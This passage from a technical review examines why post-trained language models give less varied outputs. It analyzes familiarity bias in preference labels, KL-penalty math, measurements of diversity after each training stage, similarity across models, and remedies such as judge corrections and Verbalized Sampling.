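This product is not always narrower than the starting distribution. Suppose fine-tuning has reversed the probabilities of the three jokes, so the model tells A, B and C with probabilities of .2, .3 and .5, while the raters still find A most familiar. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as in the table, training changes these probabilities to .52, .28 and .21. The most likely joke is now A instead of C, but the effective number of jokes is still 2.8.

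If sharpening were the only change, the base model's most likely answer would stay the same, because raising probabilities to a power above 1 never changes their order. In an older test with numbers drawn from stated distributions, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that the top token had an average probability of 28% in base models and 66% in chat models, compared with an ideal of 23%. But the base and chat versions of a model shared the same top token in only 48% of cases, so sharpening was not the only change. Some of these differences may be minor, since a small shift can reorder tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

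Names in stories provide similar evidence. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that current models often write about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, although the name is uncommon in literature and web text. The post-training data for the open model OLMo 3 included 78,958 stories, and only about 3,053 of them contained one of 11 unusual words typical of these "lighthouse" stories. If post-training had only sharpened the pretraining distribution, the model should prefer a common name. The overuse of Elias fits better with the idea that a small part of the post-training data had a strong influence, though it does not explain why. One possibility raised in the paper is that post-training favors stories with the safest subject matter.

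One of Zhang and colleagues' examples fits this explanation only partly. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time and Texas 4.8%. Their chart shows that New York appears more often than California in RedPajama, a large collection of pretraining text. If those frequencies reflect the base model's probabilities well, sharpening should have made New York the favorite. However, "New York" is also a city, which probably inflates its count.

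### Narrowing without a familiarity bias

Reward maximization alone can remove variety. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question with two answers, where 51% of people prefer one of them. A reward model that represents this preference perfectly gives that answer a slightly higher score. Without a KL penalty, the language model that earns the most reward gives the majority's answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

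A KL penalty makes the result less extreme. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model gives each as often as people prefer it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, so a 51% preference becomes 60% and a 70% preference becomes 99.98%. Any consistent preference would have this effect, including a justified one or one unrelated to familiarity.

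Xiao and colleagues also object to the penalty itself, because it pulls the trained model toward the starting model's most likely answers. Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, but the starting model recommends coffee 80% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 1, the trained model recommends tea only 37% of the time, even though the raters in this example have no familiarity bias and the reward is exactly right. Xiao and colleagues say that replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of the difference between distributions does not remove the problem.

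Whether the model should match the split in people's preferences depends on the question. If 70% of people find one explanation clearer, giving everyone that explanation seems reasonable, but it seems less reasonable to recommend tea to everyone because 70% of people prefer it.

The explanations predict different results when answers are exactly equal in quality. Training on unbiased labels with a KL penalty would leave the answers in their original proportions, whereas a familiarity bias would make the more likely answers even more likely. These predictions are difficult to test on existing models because exact ties are hard to find.

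Later theoretical work disagrees about whether the KL penalty protects against collapse or causes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives some probability to every output the starting model could produce. That rules out total collapse, but an answer with a probability of .0002 would still almost never appear. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity declines continuously without the penalty, and that with it, a reasonably capable model keeps some of its diversity but is less accurate on the training problems. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and the penalty only opposes it.

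In "KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse" (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues argue, as other researchers summarize it, that the objective specifies a target with a single peak. In the formula for $\pi^*$, the optimum approaches the starting model as $\beta$ grows and the single best-scoring answer as $\beta$ shrinks. A penalty can therefore preserve more variety than no penalty and still produce an optimum that is nearly all one answer.

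But the optimum can also have several peaks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* describes a reward that is positive for outputs the starting model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. With the right values, training recovers the desired mixture exactly. Ordinary preference labels lack this correction because they compare individual answers and don't record how often the model gives each one. *SAGE* (2026) makes a related point about problems with checkable answers. If two correct solutions start with probabilities of .1 and .001 and get the same reward, the optimum keeps the common one 100 times as likely as the rare one.

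The direction of the divergence also matters when a network can't match the target exactly. By the identity above, training minimizes $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over what the trained model writes. Writing something the target makes very unlikely raises this divergence a lot, while leaving out something the target includes raises it much less. Suppose the target is half puns and half anecdotes, with a one-in-a-million chance of nonsense. A model that tells only puns has a divergence of 0.69. A model that tells both equally but writes nonsense 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.06, so minimizing the divergence favors the model that tells only puns.

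Researchers call this behavior mode-seeking. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the divergence between the trained and starting models in both directions during reinforcement learning. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the divergence that training penalizes, but the divergence measured from the starting model's outputs fell much more slowly. This suggests that what the trained model still wrote stayed close to the starting model, but that it had dropped some of the starting model's approaches.

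*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that collapse also happens under the reversed penalty when the reward difference is large enough relative to $\beta$. If one strategy starts at 50% and scores 1 point higher than every other strategy, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then all the others together keep at most 5%. That is still much more than the 0.005% or so they would keep under the usual penalty.

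DPO has the same optimum in theory but may approach it differently. Earlier studies found that it lowers the probability of rejected responses unevenly and can shift probability to outputs that nobody chose. Both effects can occur without a preference for familiar text.

### Diversity after each stage of training

If biased preference labels were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the drop in diversity should occur after supervised fine-tuning, when training first uses those labels.

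Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity in 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The developers had trained the base model in three ways. The Think models went through fine-tuning on reasoning by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Instruct models went through the same three stages, but their example answers came from more sources. The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning.

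Each model answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics, code and stories. Karouzos and colleagues turned the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and measured diversity as the average distance between answers to the same prompt. They excluded the Think models' reasoning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

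| Models | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning caused the largest loss in both lines that used it. The −38 for Instruct is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning, because its developers started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. Diversity first fell to 38% of the base level, then rose to 62% when the model learned from a wider range of answers. DPO then removed 23 points, more than a third of what was left.

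Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the training data. Two related teacher models write in similar ways, so a model that imitates them learns a narrow range of answers, which leaves little diversity for DPO to remove. Their comparison supports this explanation but can't establish it, because it covers only two lines, which also differ in their starting points and answer formats. The format doesn't seem to be responsible, since making the Think models skip their written reasoning did not restore the diversity of their final answers, except for a slight increase on a few tasks such as story writing.

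The table also doesn't show that human raters caused the losses during DPO. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs come from Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and GPT models judged other pairs. A familiarity bias could still have entered through the AI judges, or because the stronger model's answers were more conventional. It could even have contributed to the losses during fine-tuning, if preference training had made the teacher models less varied.

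Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. With wrong answers excluded, 83% of the loss remained for instructions with strict format requirements, and 38% and less than 10% remained for the two sets of coding problems. For mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, so more than a third of the apparent collapse came from the model making fewer kinds of errors. These filtered figures are more relevant to $\gamma$ because its derivation concerns equally good responses.

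No such filter exists for stories. Of the 16 stories generated per prompt, about 6.9 were effectively different for the base model, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model. The Think and Instruct models' stories were probably much better overall, because base models often wander off the prompt. But if the judge favors predictable text, part of the measured improvement could be due to that bias.

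On story prompts, the Think model's wording became more varied while its stories became more similar in meaning. A measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The wording figure may have started low because the base model repeated itself within stories. Counting only distinct words would not have shown the loss of variety in meaning.

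In 2025, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for Tülu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1 70B. They had the models continue poems and defined diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between the continuations. The base model scored 45.4%, the fine-tuned model 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%. Fine-tuning removed more percentage points than DPO, but each stage roughly halved the remaining diversity. Tülu 3's preference labels came mostly from an AI model, so this is again weak evidence about human raters.

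By contrast, Liu found that fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, got answers that all meant essentially the same thing. Peeperkorn and colleagues also found that diversity fell most steeply at DPO, in stories. Karouzos and colleagues' explanation, that DPO has more variety to remove after fine-tuning on a wide range of examples, could reconcile these results. The OLMo-2 and Zephyr stories discussed earlier became more predictable to outside models mainly during fine-tuning, though predictability and variety are different measurements.

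Fine-tuning can reduce variety simply because the number of examples is limited. If ten jokes are equally common and a training set contains ten random ones, about 6.5 different jokes will appear on average. A model that closely reproduces the training set will never tell the others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested errors of this general kind with invented languages whose true probabilities were known. For each language, it reports results from 10,000 small models trained on different amounts of text. With very little text, errors in estimating the probabilities were enough to make the models too narrow, even without preference data.

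The format of a prompt may also narrow outputs. Chat models receive prompts in a template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Yun and colleagues reported in 2025 that these templates reduce the diversity of outputs. Comparing a base model without a template to a chat model with one would then attribute some of the template's effect to training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a related failure, in which a trained model can state how a population's answers would be distributed but doesn't reproduce that distribution when asked for one answer at a time. The paper traces the failure to post-training by comparing base and trained models, but this comparison doesn't identify which stage of post-training is responsible.

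### Similarity between models

If several companies' base models learn from similar web text, they will give similar answers high probability, and sharpening will make their outputs more alike. Two models that each tell the three jokes with probabilities of .5, .3 and .2 will tell the same joke 38% of the time before sharpening and 64% of the time after sharpening with a $\gamma$ of 3.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied this similarity with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them. They measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where 1 means two texts have the same representation. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of requests. Between different models, the averages ranged from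 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

The similarity scale makes these numbers hard to interpret. Responses to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, which raises their score. Jiang and colleagues note in the current version of their paper that unrelated responses are not a matched baseline.

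*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison using responses from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of response pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so the stricter comparison reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

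For one request, a metaphor about time, Schaeffer and colleagues also had an AI model label the ideas in the responses. They asked 15 newer models 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and a weaver, which Jiang and colleagues had described as the other main metaphor, appeared in 13.6%. Among the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. A river appeared in 90.2% of the older models' responses. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so other topics would probably show less agreement.

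People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither study measured how often people would choose that comparison today. If 80% of people also wrote about a river, the models would be reproducing human habits, but if only 30% did, something in training must have increased the share. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of human answers to three prompts but left it out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

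Even if models' answers were clearly more alike than human answers, that wouldn't show that biased raters were the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share sources of data or train on text written by other companies' models. A model that copies another's answers will resemble it whatever the raters preferred. Model families also differ in their habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Google's Gemma models tend to use the name Elara, while other models tend to use Elias. If every model had narrowed to the most common names in web text, the names they use most should be more alike.

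### Changing the bias and measuring the result

In their abstract for ICML 2026, Zhang and colleagues claim that typicality bias "plays a central role in mode collapse". Their evidence is the regressions on human ratings, the derivation of $\gamma$, and experiments in which a different prompt restores some of the lost diversity. They did not train models on labels with different amounts of bias and compare the variety of the outputs. Without that comparison, most of the collapse could come from fine-tuning data or reward maximization, even if the bias is real and the derivation is correct.

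Two experiments described earlier come fairly close to testing whether training turns a small preference into narrower outputs, but neither shows how varied the outputs became. Li and colleagues trained models on labels from different AI judges, and Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model only for its own confidence.

A direct test would start with several thousand pairs of responses that careful raters consider equally good. Researchers would create four sets of labels for these pairs, with the more predictable response winning 43%, 50%, 57%, and 65% of the time. They would train copies of the same fine-tuned model on each set, keeping everything else unchanged, then give each copy new prompts and sample many answers.

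If familiarity bias causes narrowing, the 57% copy should be less diverse than the 50% copy, and the 65% copy less diverse still. The 43% copy should be the most diverse, unless its preference for improbable text mostly produces nonsense. Repeating the experiment with different values of $\beta$ would test the formula more closely, because the effect should grow as $\beta$ shrinks. Starting some copies from a base model and others from a fine-tuned model would show how much the assumption about the starting distribution matters.

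The experiment also needs a control for preference collapse. Researchers could choose pairs of responses in which having more concrete examples is unrelated to predictability, then label them so that the response with more examples wins 57% of the time. If a copy of the model trained on these labels loses as much variety as the one trained to favor predictable text, then any consistent preference narrows the outputs, and familiarity has no special role. If all the copies remain about equally varied, something other than the preference labels is more likely to cause mode collapse in that model.

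## Ways to correct the bias or its effects

Where to apply a correction depends on what makes the model's outputs less varied. If biased labels cause most of the loss, better labels or judges should restore the variety. If narrow fine-tuning data or reward maximization causes it, the model could still tell the same coffee joke every time even after developers removed the bias completely. Some of the methods below try to remove the bias from a judge or a reward, while others try to make the model's outputs more varied without removing it.

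### Correcting an AI judge with examples

Ohi and colleagues tried to correct AI judges by showing them the kind of text they misjudge. For every text in a training set, they computed

$$\text{RS} = |\,\text{LS}^* + \text{US}^*\,|$$

where LS\* is the text's log-probability and US\* is the judge's score minus the human score, both rescaled to average 0 and lie between −1 and 1. A probable sentence that the judge overrates, with values of .8 and .6, gets 1.4. An equally probable sentence that the judge underrates, with values of .8 and −.6, gets only .2. Improbable sentences that the judge underrates also get high values.

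The researchers put the eight texts with the highest values into the judge's prompt, with their human scores, and compared the results with those from a prompt with eight random examples. The table shows BiasScore, the measure of likelihood bias described earlier, and the judge's rank correlation with human scores.

| Task and criterion | GPT-3.5 bias | Llama-2-13B bias | GPT-3.5 agreement with people | Llama-2-13B agreement with people |
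|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text, relevance | .43 to .31 | .28 to .15 | .35 to .38 | .25 to .23 |
| Data-to-text, fluency | .26 to .29 | .20 to .00 | .41 to .55 | .33 to .52 |
| Data-to-text, all criteria | .38 to .32 | .17 to .02 | .48 to .58 | .40 to .46 |
| Grammar correction, both criteria | .43 to .37 | .21 to .18 | .45 to .52 | .48 to .52 |

The method nearly eliminated Llama's overall bias on data-to-text but removed only about a sixth of GPT-3.5's. Both changes narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the overall changes in grammar correction were not significant. GPT-3.5 may have benefited less because Ohi and colleagues had to choose examples for it using Llama's probabilities, so some of the texts may not have been the most predictable for GPT-3.5.

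The judges also agreed with people more in most cases, but reduced bias may not be the reason. GPT-3.5's agreement on fluency rose from .41 to .55 even though its bias rose slightly. The chosen examples are extreme cases, which may be better than random ones for teaching a judge how people use the scale. To test this, one could choose the examples on which the judge and people disagree most, regardless of how probable the text is.

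The correction also can't remove a bias that people share, because the examples teach the judge to score more like a person. Ohi and colleagues add that eight worked examples take up a lot of the prompt when the texts are long, as in summarization, and suggest fine-tuning the judge instead. Current models accept much longer prompts, so the cost of processing the examples is probably the bigger obstacle now.

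### Asking the judge a different question

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, replaced separate scores with direct comparisons. The original judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then averaged the five scores. In their version, the judge sees both answers together and must choose the better one on each quality. The answer that wins on at least three wins overall. The idea is that an appealing style can raise all five separate scores at once, but has less influence when the judge must decide which answer is more accurate.

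One test of self-preference had 20 models answer 100 prompts and judge pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other. Each judge's self-preference score was the percentage of pairs in which it picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, minus a baseline. The baseline was how often the judge picked one designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and had a baseline of 43.4%, so its score was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −22.9 points, meaning it favored other models' answers.

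Forced choices reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in the strongly biased models. A reduction of that size would lower LongCat's score to about 21 points, so most of the bias would remain.

Yang and colleagues did not test whether the method reduces familiarity bias. Subtracting the baseline doesn't seem to remove a judge's general preferences for a style, although they argue that it does. The designated answer is chosen arbitrarily from the two, so even a judge with a perfectly consistent taste would pick it about half the time. If a judge always chose the answer it found more predictable, and always found its own more predictable, its score would be 100 − 50, or 50 points. Their measure therefore counts familiarity bias as self-preference, and some of the 31.5% could be a reduction in familiarity bias. But splitting a judgment into criteria may not remove the bias, since Ohi and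 colleagues found it in scores for single criteria such as relevance.

### Combining judges

A panel of judges from different model families dilutes each judge's preferences. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge favored its own family by 6.7 points on average, compared with the other judges. In a panel of four equally weighted judges, that preference contributes a quarter as much, about 1.7 points. If chatbots from all four families are competing, each gets a similar boost and their order barely changes, but a chatbot from a fifth family gets no boost. Awuni and colleagues showed that the choice of judges changes many results, but they did not show that a balanced panel comes closer to human judgment.

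A panel could also give a judge less weight on answers that are much more predictable to it than to the other judges. Halving the same-family judge's weight would reduce the 1.7 points to about 1. This method requires the judges' probabilities, which companies often don't provide. It could also reduce accuracy on factual questions, where an answer may be more predictable to a judge because it is correct. Neither version of a panel removes a preference that all the judges share.

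### Correcting labels with matched pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the bias in reward models by adding training pairs that contradict it. For each of the five features described earlier, such as jargon, they added pairs of responses and labeled the one that exaggerated the feature as the loser. They then fine-tuned the reward models on the expanded data.

After the correction, the average gap between the reward models' rate of choosing the exaggerated version and people's rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of pairs on which the model disagreed with the human majority fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The two results can differ because the first measure compares only overall rates, not choices on individual pairs. If people prefer the jargon version in 50 of 100 pairs and the reward model prefers it in the other 50, their rates are identical but they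 disagree on every pair. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

The same method could work for predictability, using two versions of a response that differ only in how common their wording is. But always labeling the predictable version as the loser can easily overcorrect. Suppose that in the original data, the more predictable of two equally good responses wins 57% of the time. If the added pairs make up 12% of the expanded data, the overall rate falls to 50%. If they make up 25%, it falls to 43%, which is an equally strong bias in favor of unusual wording. Labeling the added pairs as ties, or letting each version win half the time, would avoid overcorrecting but would need more pairs to dilute the original bias.

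Zhang and colleagues leave correcting typicality bias in reward models to future work. They point to methods that adjust a finished reward model's scores for length and style, and to one that calibrates scores with public rankings from Chatbot Arena.

### Subtracting predictability from the reward

Since the proposed bias is a term added to the reward, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, a developer could try to subtract it. If the developer subtracts $\lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the sharpening exponent from the previous section becomes

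$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha - \lambda}{\beta}$$

When $\lambda$ equals $\alpha$, the exponent is 1 and equally good answers keep their original proportions. The next table applies this to the three equally funny jokes, again with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Amount subtracted ($\lambda$) | Exponent | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | .78 | .17 | .05 |
| 0.2 | 1 | .50 | .30 | .20 |
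| 0.3 | 0 | .33 | .33 | .33 |
| 0.4 | −1 | .19 | .32 | .48 |

Subtracting twice the right amount reverses the order of the jokes, so the least familiar one becomes the most common. This is harmless when all three jokes are good, but a language model can also produce an enormous number of nonsensical texts, each very improbable. With an exponent of 0 or below, only the quality part of the reward keeps the model from writing them, and a reward model trained on few such texts may not score them low enough. The least probable continuations in the likelihood trap experiment were gibberish, and Nik Khah and Bahreini's stories became less coherent at higher sampling temperatures.

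The danger also shows in the training objective, if the starting model is used to measure predictability. The KL penalty can be split into two parts:

$$-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_{\text{start}}]$$

The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards text that is likely under the starting model. Subtracting $\lambda \log \pi_{\text{start}}$ from the reward weakens only the second part, which keeps the model's output close to fluent text.

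A developer would also have to know $\alpha$. If half of the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 reflects clearer writing, subtracting all of it would penalize clarity. With the 200-token responses and the $\beta$ of 0.1 used earlier, the odds of the more typical kind of answer would be about six times lower than they should be.

### Rewarding variety during training

Developers can also reward variety directly. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Chung and colleagues (2025), who modified post-training for creative writing, and by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) on diverse preference optimization. Rewarding variety requires comparing an answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt, which ordinary preference training doesn't do. A joke, for example, earns less reward as it becomes more common in the model's outputs, whether it became common because of raters' taste, the fine-tuning data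 or the optimization.

A reward for both quality and variety can favor nonsense if it adds the two scores, and multiplying them helps prevent this. In an invented example, a familiar joke scores .8 for quality and .1 for difference from the other answers, a fresh joke scores .7 and .9, and a string of random words scores .05 and 1. Adding the scores gives .9, 1.6 and 1.05, which ranks the random words above the familiar joke. Multiplying them gives .08, .63 and .05, which ranks the random words last. Both methods still depend on the judge of quality. A judge with a familiarity bias would score the fresh joke too low, and the variety term would have to be large enough to make up for it.

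*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with checkable answers, warns that a distinct solution can pass a quality check and still be risky or costly. It recommends reporting correctness, risk and cost alongside the number of different solutions.

A developer can probably also avoid some of the loss by fine-tuning on more varied examples, as the comparison of Olmo 3 models suggested. This doesn't require correcting for raters' preferences.

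*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some of a trained model's layers with the corresponding layers from its base model. In three model families, this produced more varied responses to questions with many valid answers, and a high share of the responses were still correct. Replacing the same number of the earliest or latest layers worked less well.

*CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts weights to make a model's associations more varied. In one test, models had to list words as unrelated to one another as possible. Before the adjustment, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, on average across six models. The adjustment reduced that share by 10.2 percentage points and raised the entropy of the vocabulary by 0.59, which is equivalent to using about 1.8 times as many words equally often. "Quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model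 families. Both are rare in ordinary English, so a general preference for common words doesn't explain why models repeat them, though they may still be typical answers to this request.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. The full prompt specifies a fixed list format, with each entry containing a response and "the estimated probability from 0.0 to 1.0 of this response". In one variant, the user asks the model to reason before it writes the list. In another, the user collects several lists over a conversation.

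Their explanation is that different prompts collapse to different modes. Suppose training has made a model always give its single most likely output. Asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke. Asked for five, it gives a list, and picking from the list at random gives each joke a 20% chance. Asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives a small distribution, and picking according to the stated probabilities can reproduce the base model's proportions.

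The proof shows that such an output could match the base model, but not that a trained model will produce it. It sets the stated probabilities equal to the base model's and requires a list of every possible response, so a list of five jokes doesn't meet that requirement when thousands are possible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the stated probabilities will contain errors, and they show that the resulting distribution is only as accurate as those probabilities.

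They have some evidence that models can state useful probabilities. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave for US states, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama. But most of their experiments count all the responses in the lists rather than using the stated probabilities to choose among them. These experiments therefore test the effect of asking for probabilities rather than of sampling from them.

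#### Diversity and quality

For creative writing, Zhang and colleagues compared prompts that asked for one response, a list of five responses, or five responses with their probabilities. They collected 30 responses per topic with each method. As in their Tülu 3 comparison, they scored diversity by how dissimilar the responses were. For each type of writing, 30 people also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

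| Type of writing | Measure | One response | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | diversity score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| | human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | diversity score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| | human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | diversity score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| | human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The diversity scores in the last column are 1.6 to 2.1 times those for single responses. Zhang and colleagues repeat this gain in their ICML 2026 abstract. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, achieves 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Human ratings support this result for jokes but not for stories or poems. People saw almost no difference between stories from a plain list and stories requested one at a time, so the request for probabilities seems to matter more for stories.

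These people rated only diversity, while an AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored quality. Zhang and colleagues describe the quality of the standard version as comparable to that of other methods, but in their comparison of model sizes it lowered the quality score by 4.3 points in two smaller models (GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and by 2.7 points in two larger ones (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The variant with several lists raised the score by 0.7 points in the smaller models and 5.0 in the larger ones. If the judge has a familiarity bias, it may have marked the more unusual writing down unfairly, in which case the standard version lowered quality by less than these scores suggest.

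Larger models also gained more diversity, 9.6 points compared with 6.4 for the standard version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing several responses and estimating their probabilities is too demanding for weaker models. However, the comparison covers only four models from two companies, which is weak evidence for a trend.

In one of their tests, the extra variety helped train small models to solve mathematics problems, a use that doesn't depend on readers' preferences. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition problems with each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on the problems and a larger model's solutions. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics benchmarks. Training on problems written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while problems from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and those from Verbalized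 Sampling raised it to 36.1%.

Users can ask for more variety by telling the model to give only responses with probabilities below some threshold, such as 10%. Lower thresholds generally produced more varied poems, stories and jokes. On factual questions, they also produced more wrong answers, and at thresholds below 1% the models often returned nothing. A set of responses can be more varied without each response being less predictable. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked a model for improbable stories, the stories were no less predictable to a separate model that read them than ordinary ones were.

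#### Recovering the base model's diversity

Zhang and colleagues also tried Verbalized Sampling on the Tülu 3 models. After DPO, ordinary prompts gave a diversity of 10.8%, while Verbalized Sampling gave about 30%, which is 66.8% of the base model's level. Some of the base model's diversity may come from continuations that wandered off topic, so recovering all of it might not be desirable.

Verbalized Sampling also gave a diversity of about 30% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 20.8% for ordinary prompts, so the method can help even before preference training. Its success shows that trained models can still produce varied answers, but it is weak evidence that familiarity bias made their answers less varied. Asking for several answers at once would probably increase variety whatever had reduced it, because a request for five jokes implies that they should differ.

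### Independent tests

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a prompt that asks for all possible answers. They used 23 questions with a fixed set of valid answers, such as countries in North America, and 92 open-ended requests, such as a request for a joke. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides the sum by the highest total possible for that number of answers. For the questions with a fixed set of answers, it is the share of valid answers found. The table gives their results for 50 answers to each of these questions and 200 to each open-ended request.

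| Model | Questions | List of all answers | Same list prompt, with probabilities | Original Verbalized Sampling prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | fixed | 88.6% | 89.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | fixed | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| Llama 8B | open-ended | 26.1% | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | open-ended | 24.8% | 19.6% | 17.5% |

Asking for probabilities helped slightly in one case and hurt in the other three, so Liu and colleagues left Verbalized Sampling out of their main experiments. The result casts doubt on the claim that the probabilities are the main reason the method works, but it doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that lists are more varied than single answers. On factual questions, Zhang and colleagues also found only a small advantage over a plain list (67% of valid answers, compared with 64%). However, Liu and colleagues tested only two older models and didn't ask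 people how varied the answers were.

Their main experiments also show that quality falls when a prompt asks for all the answers at once. They collected 50 answers to each of a large set of real user requests. For a model picked at random from their 18, asking for all the answers at once instead of one at a time raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8 but lowered the average quality score from 4.9 to 3.7. On the 92 open-ended requests, the average length of an answer fell from 49.3 to 17.1, and answers later in a list tended to be worse.

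The quality scores came from a reward model trained on Skywork preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred response in that data was the more predictable one about 60% of the time, so the scores may undervalue unusual answers. They may also favor longer answers. Human ratings would be needed to tell how much of the drop is real.

Liu and colleagues chose a model separately for each request, since no single model gave the most varied answers to all of them. A small program that predicted the best choice raised diversity coverage to 26.3%, from 23.8% for the best single model. Choosing perfectly would have raised it to 33.0%. Switching between models can compensate for habits that differ between them but not for those they share.

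Two other studies found large differences between repeated single answers and stated distributions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced 2 different places, while one request for a distribution produced 35. The study did not test a plain list for comparison, so the difference could come entirely from asking for many places at once.

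*CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with the spread of people's answers in psychology experiments. On text-based experiments, the median divergence from the human answers was 0.11 when the researchers asked the model to predict that spread, and 0.29 when they used ten separate answers from the model. Some of the gap arises because ten answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution. Moreover, the prediction measures what the model has learned about how people differ, and a model can learn this without keeping its base model's variety.

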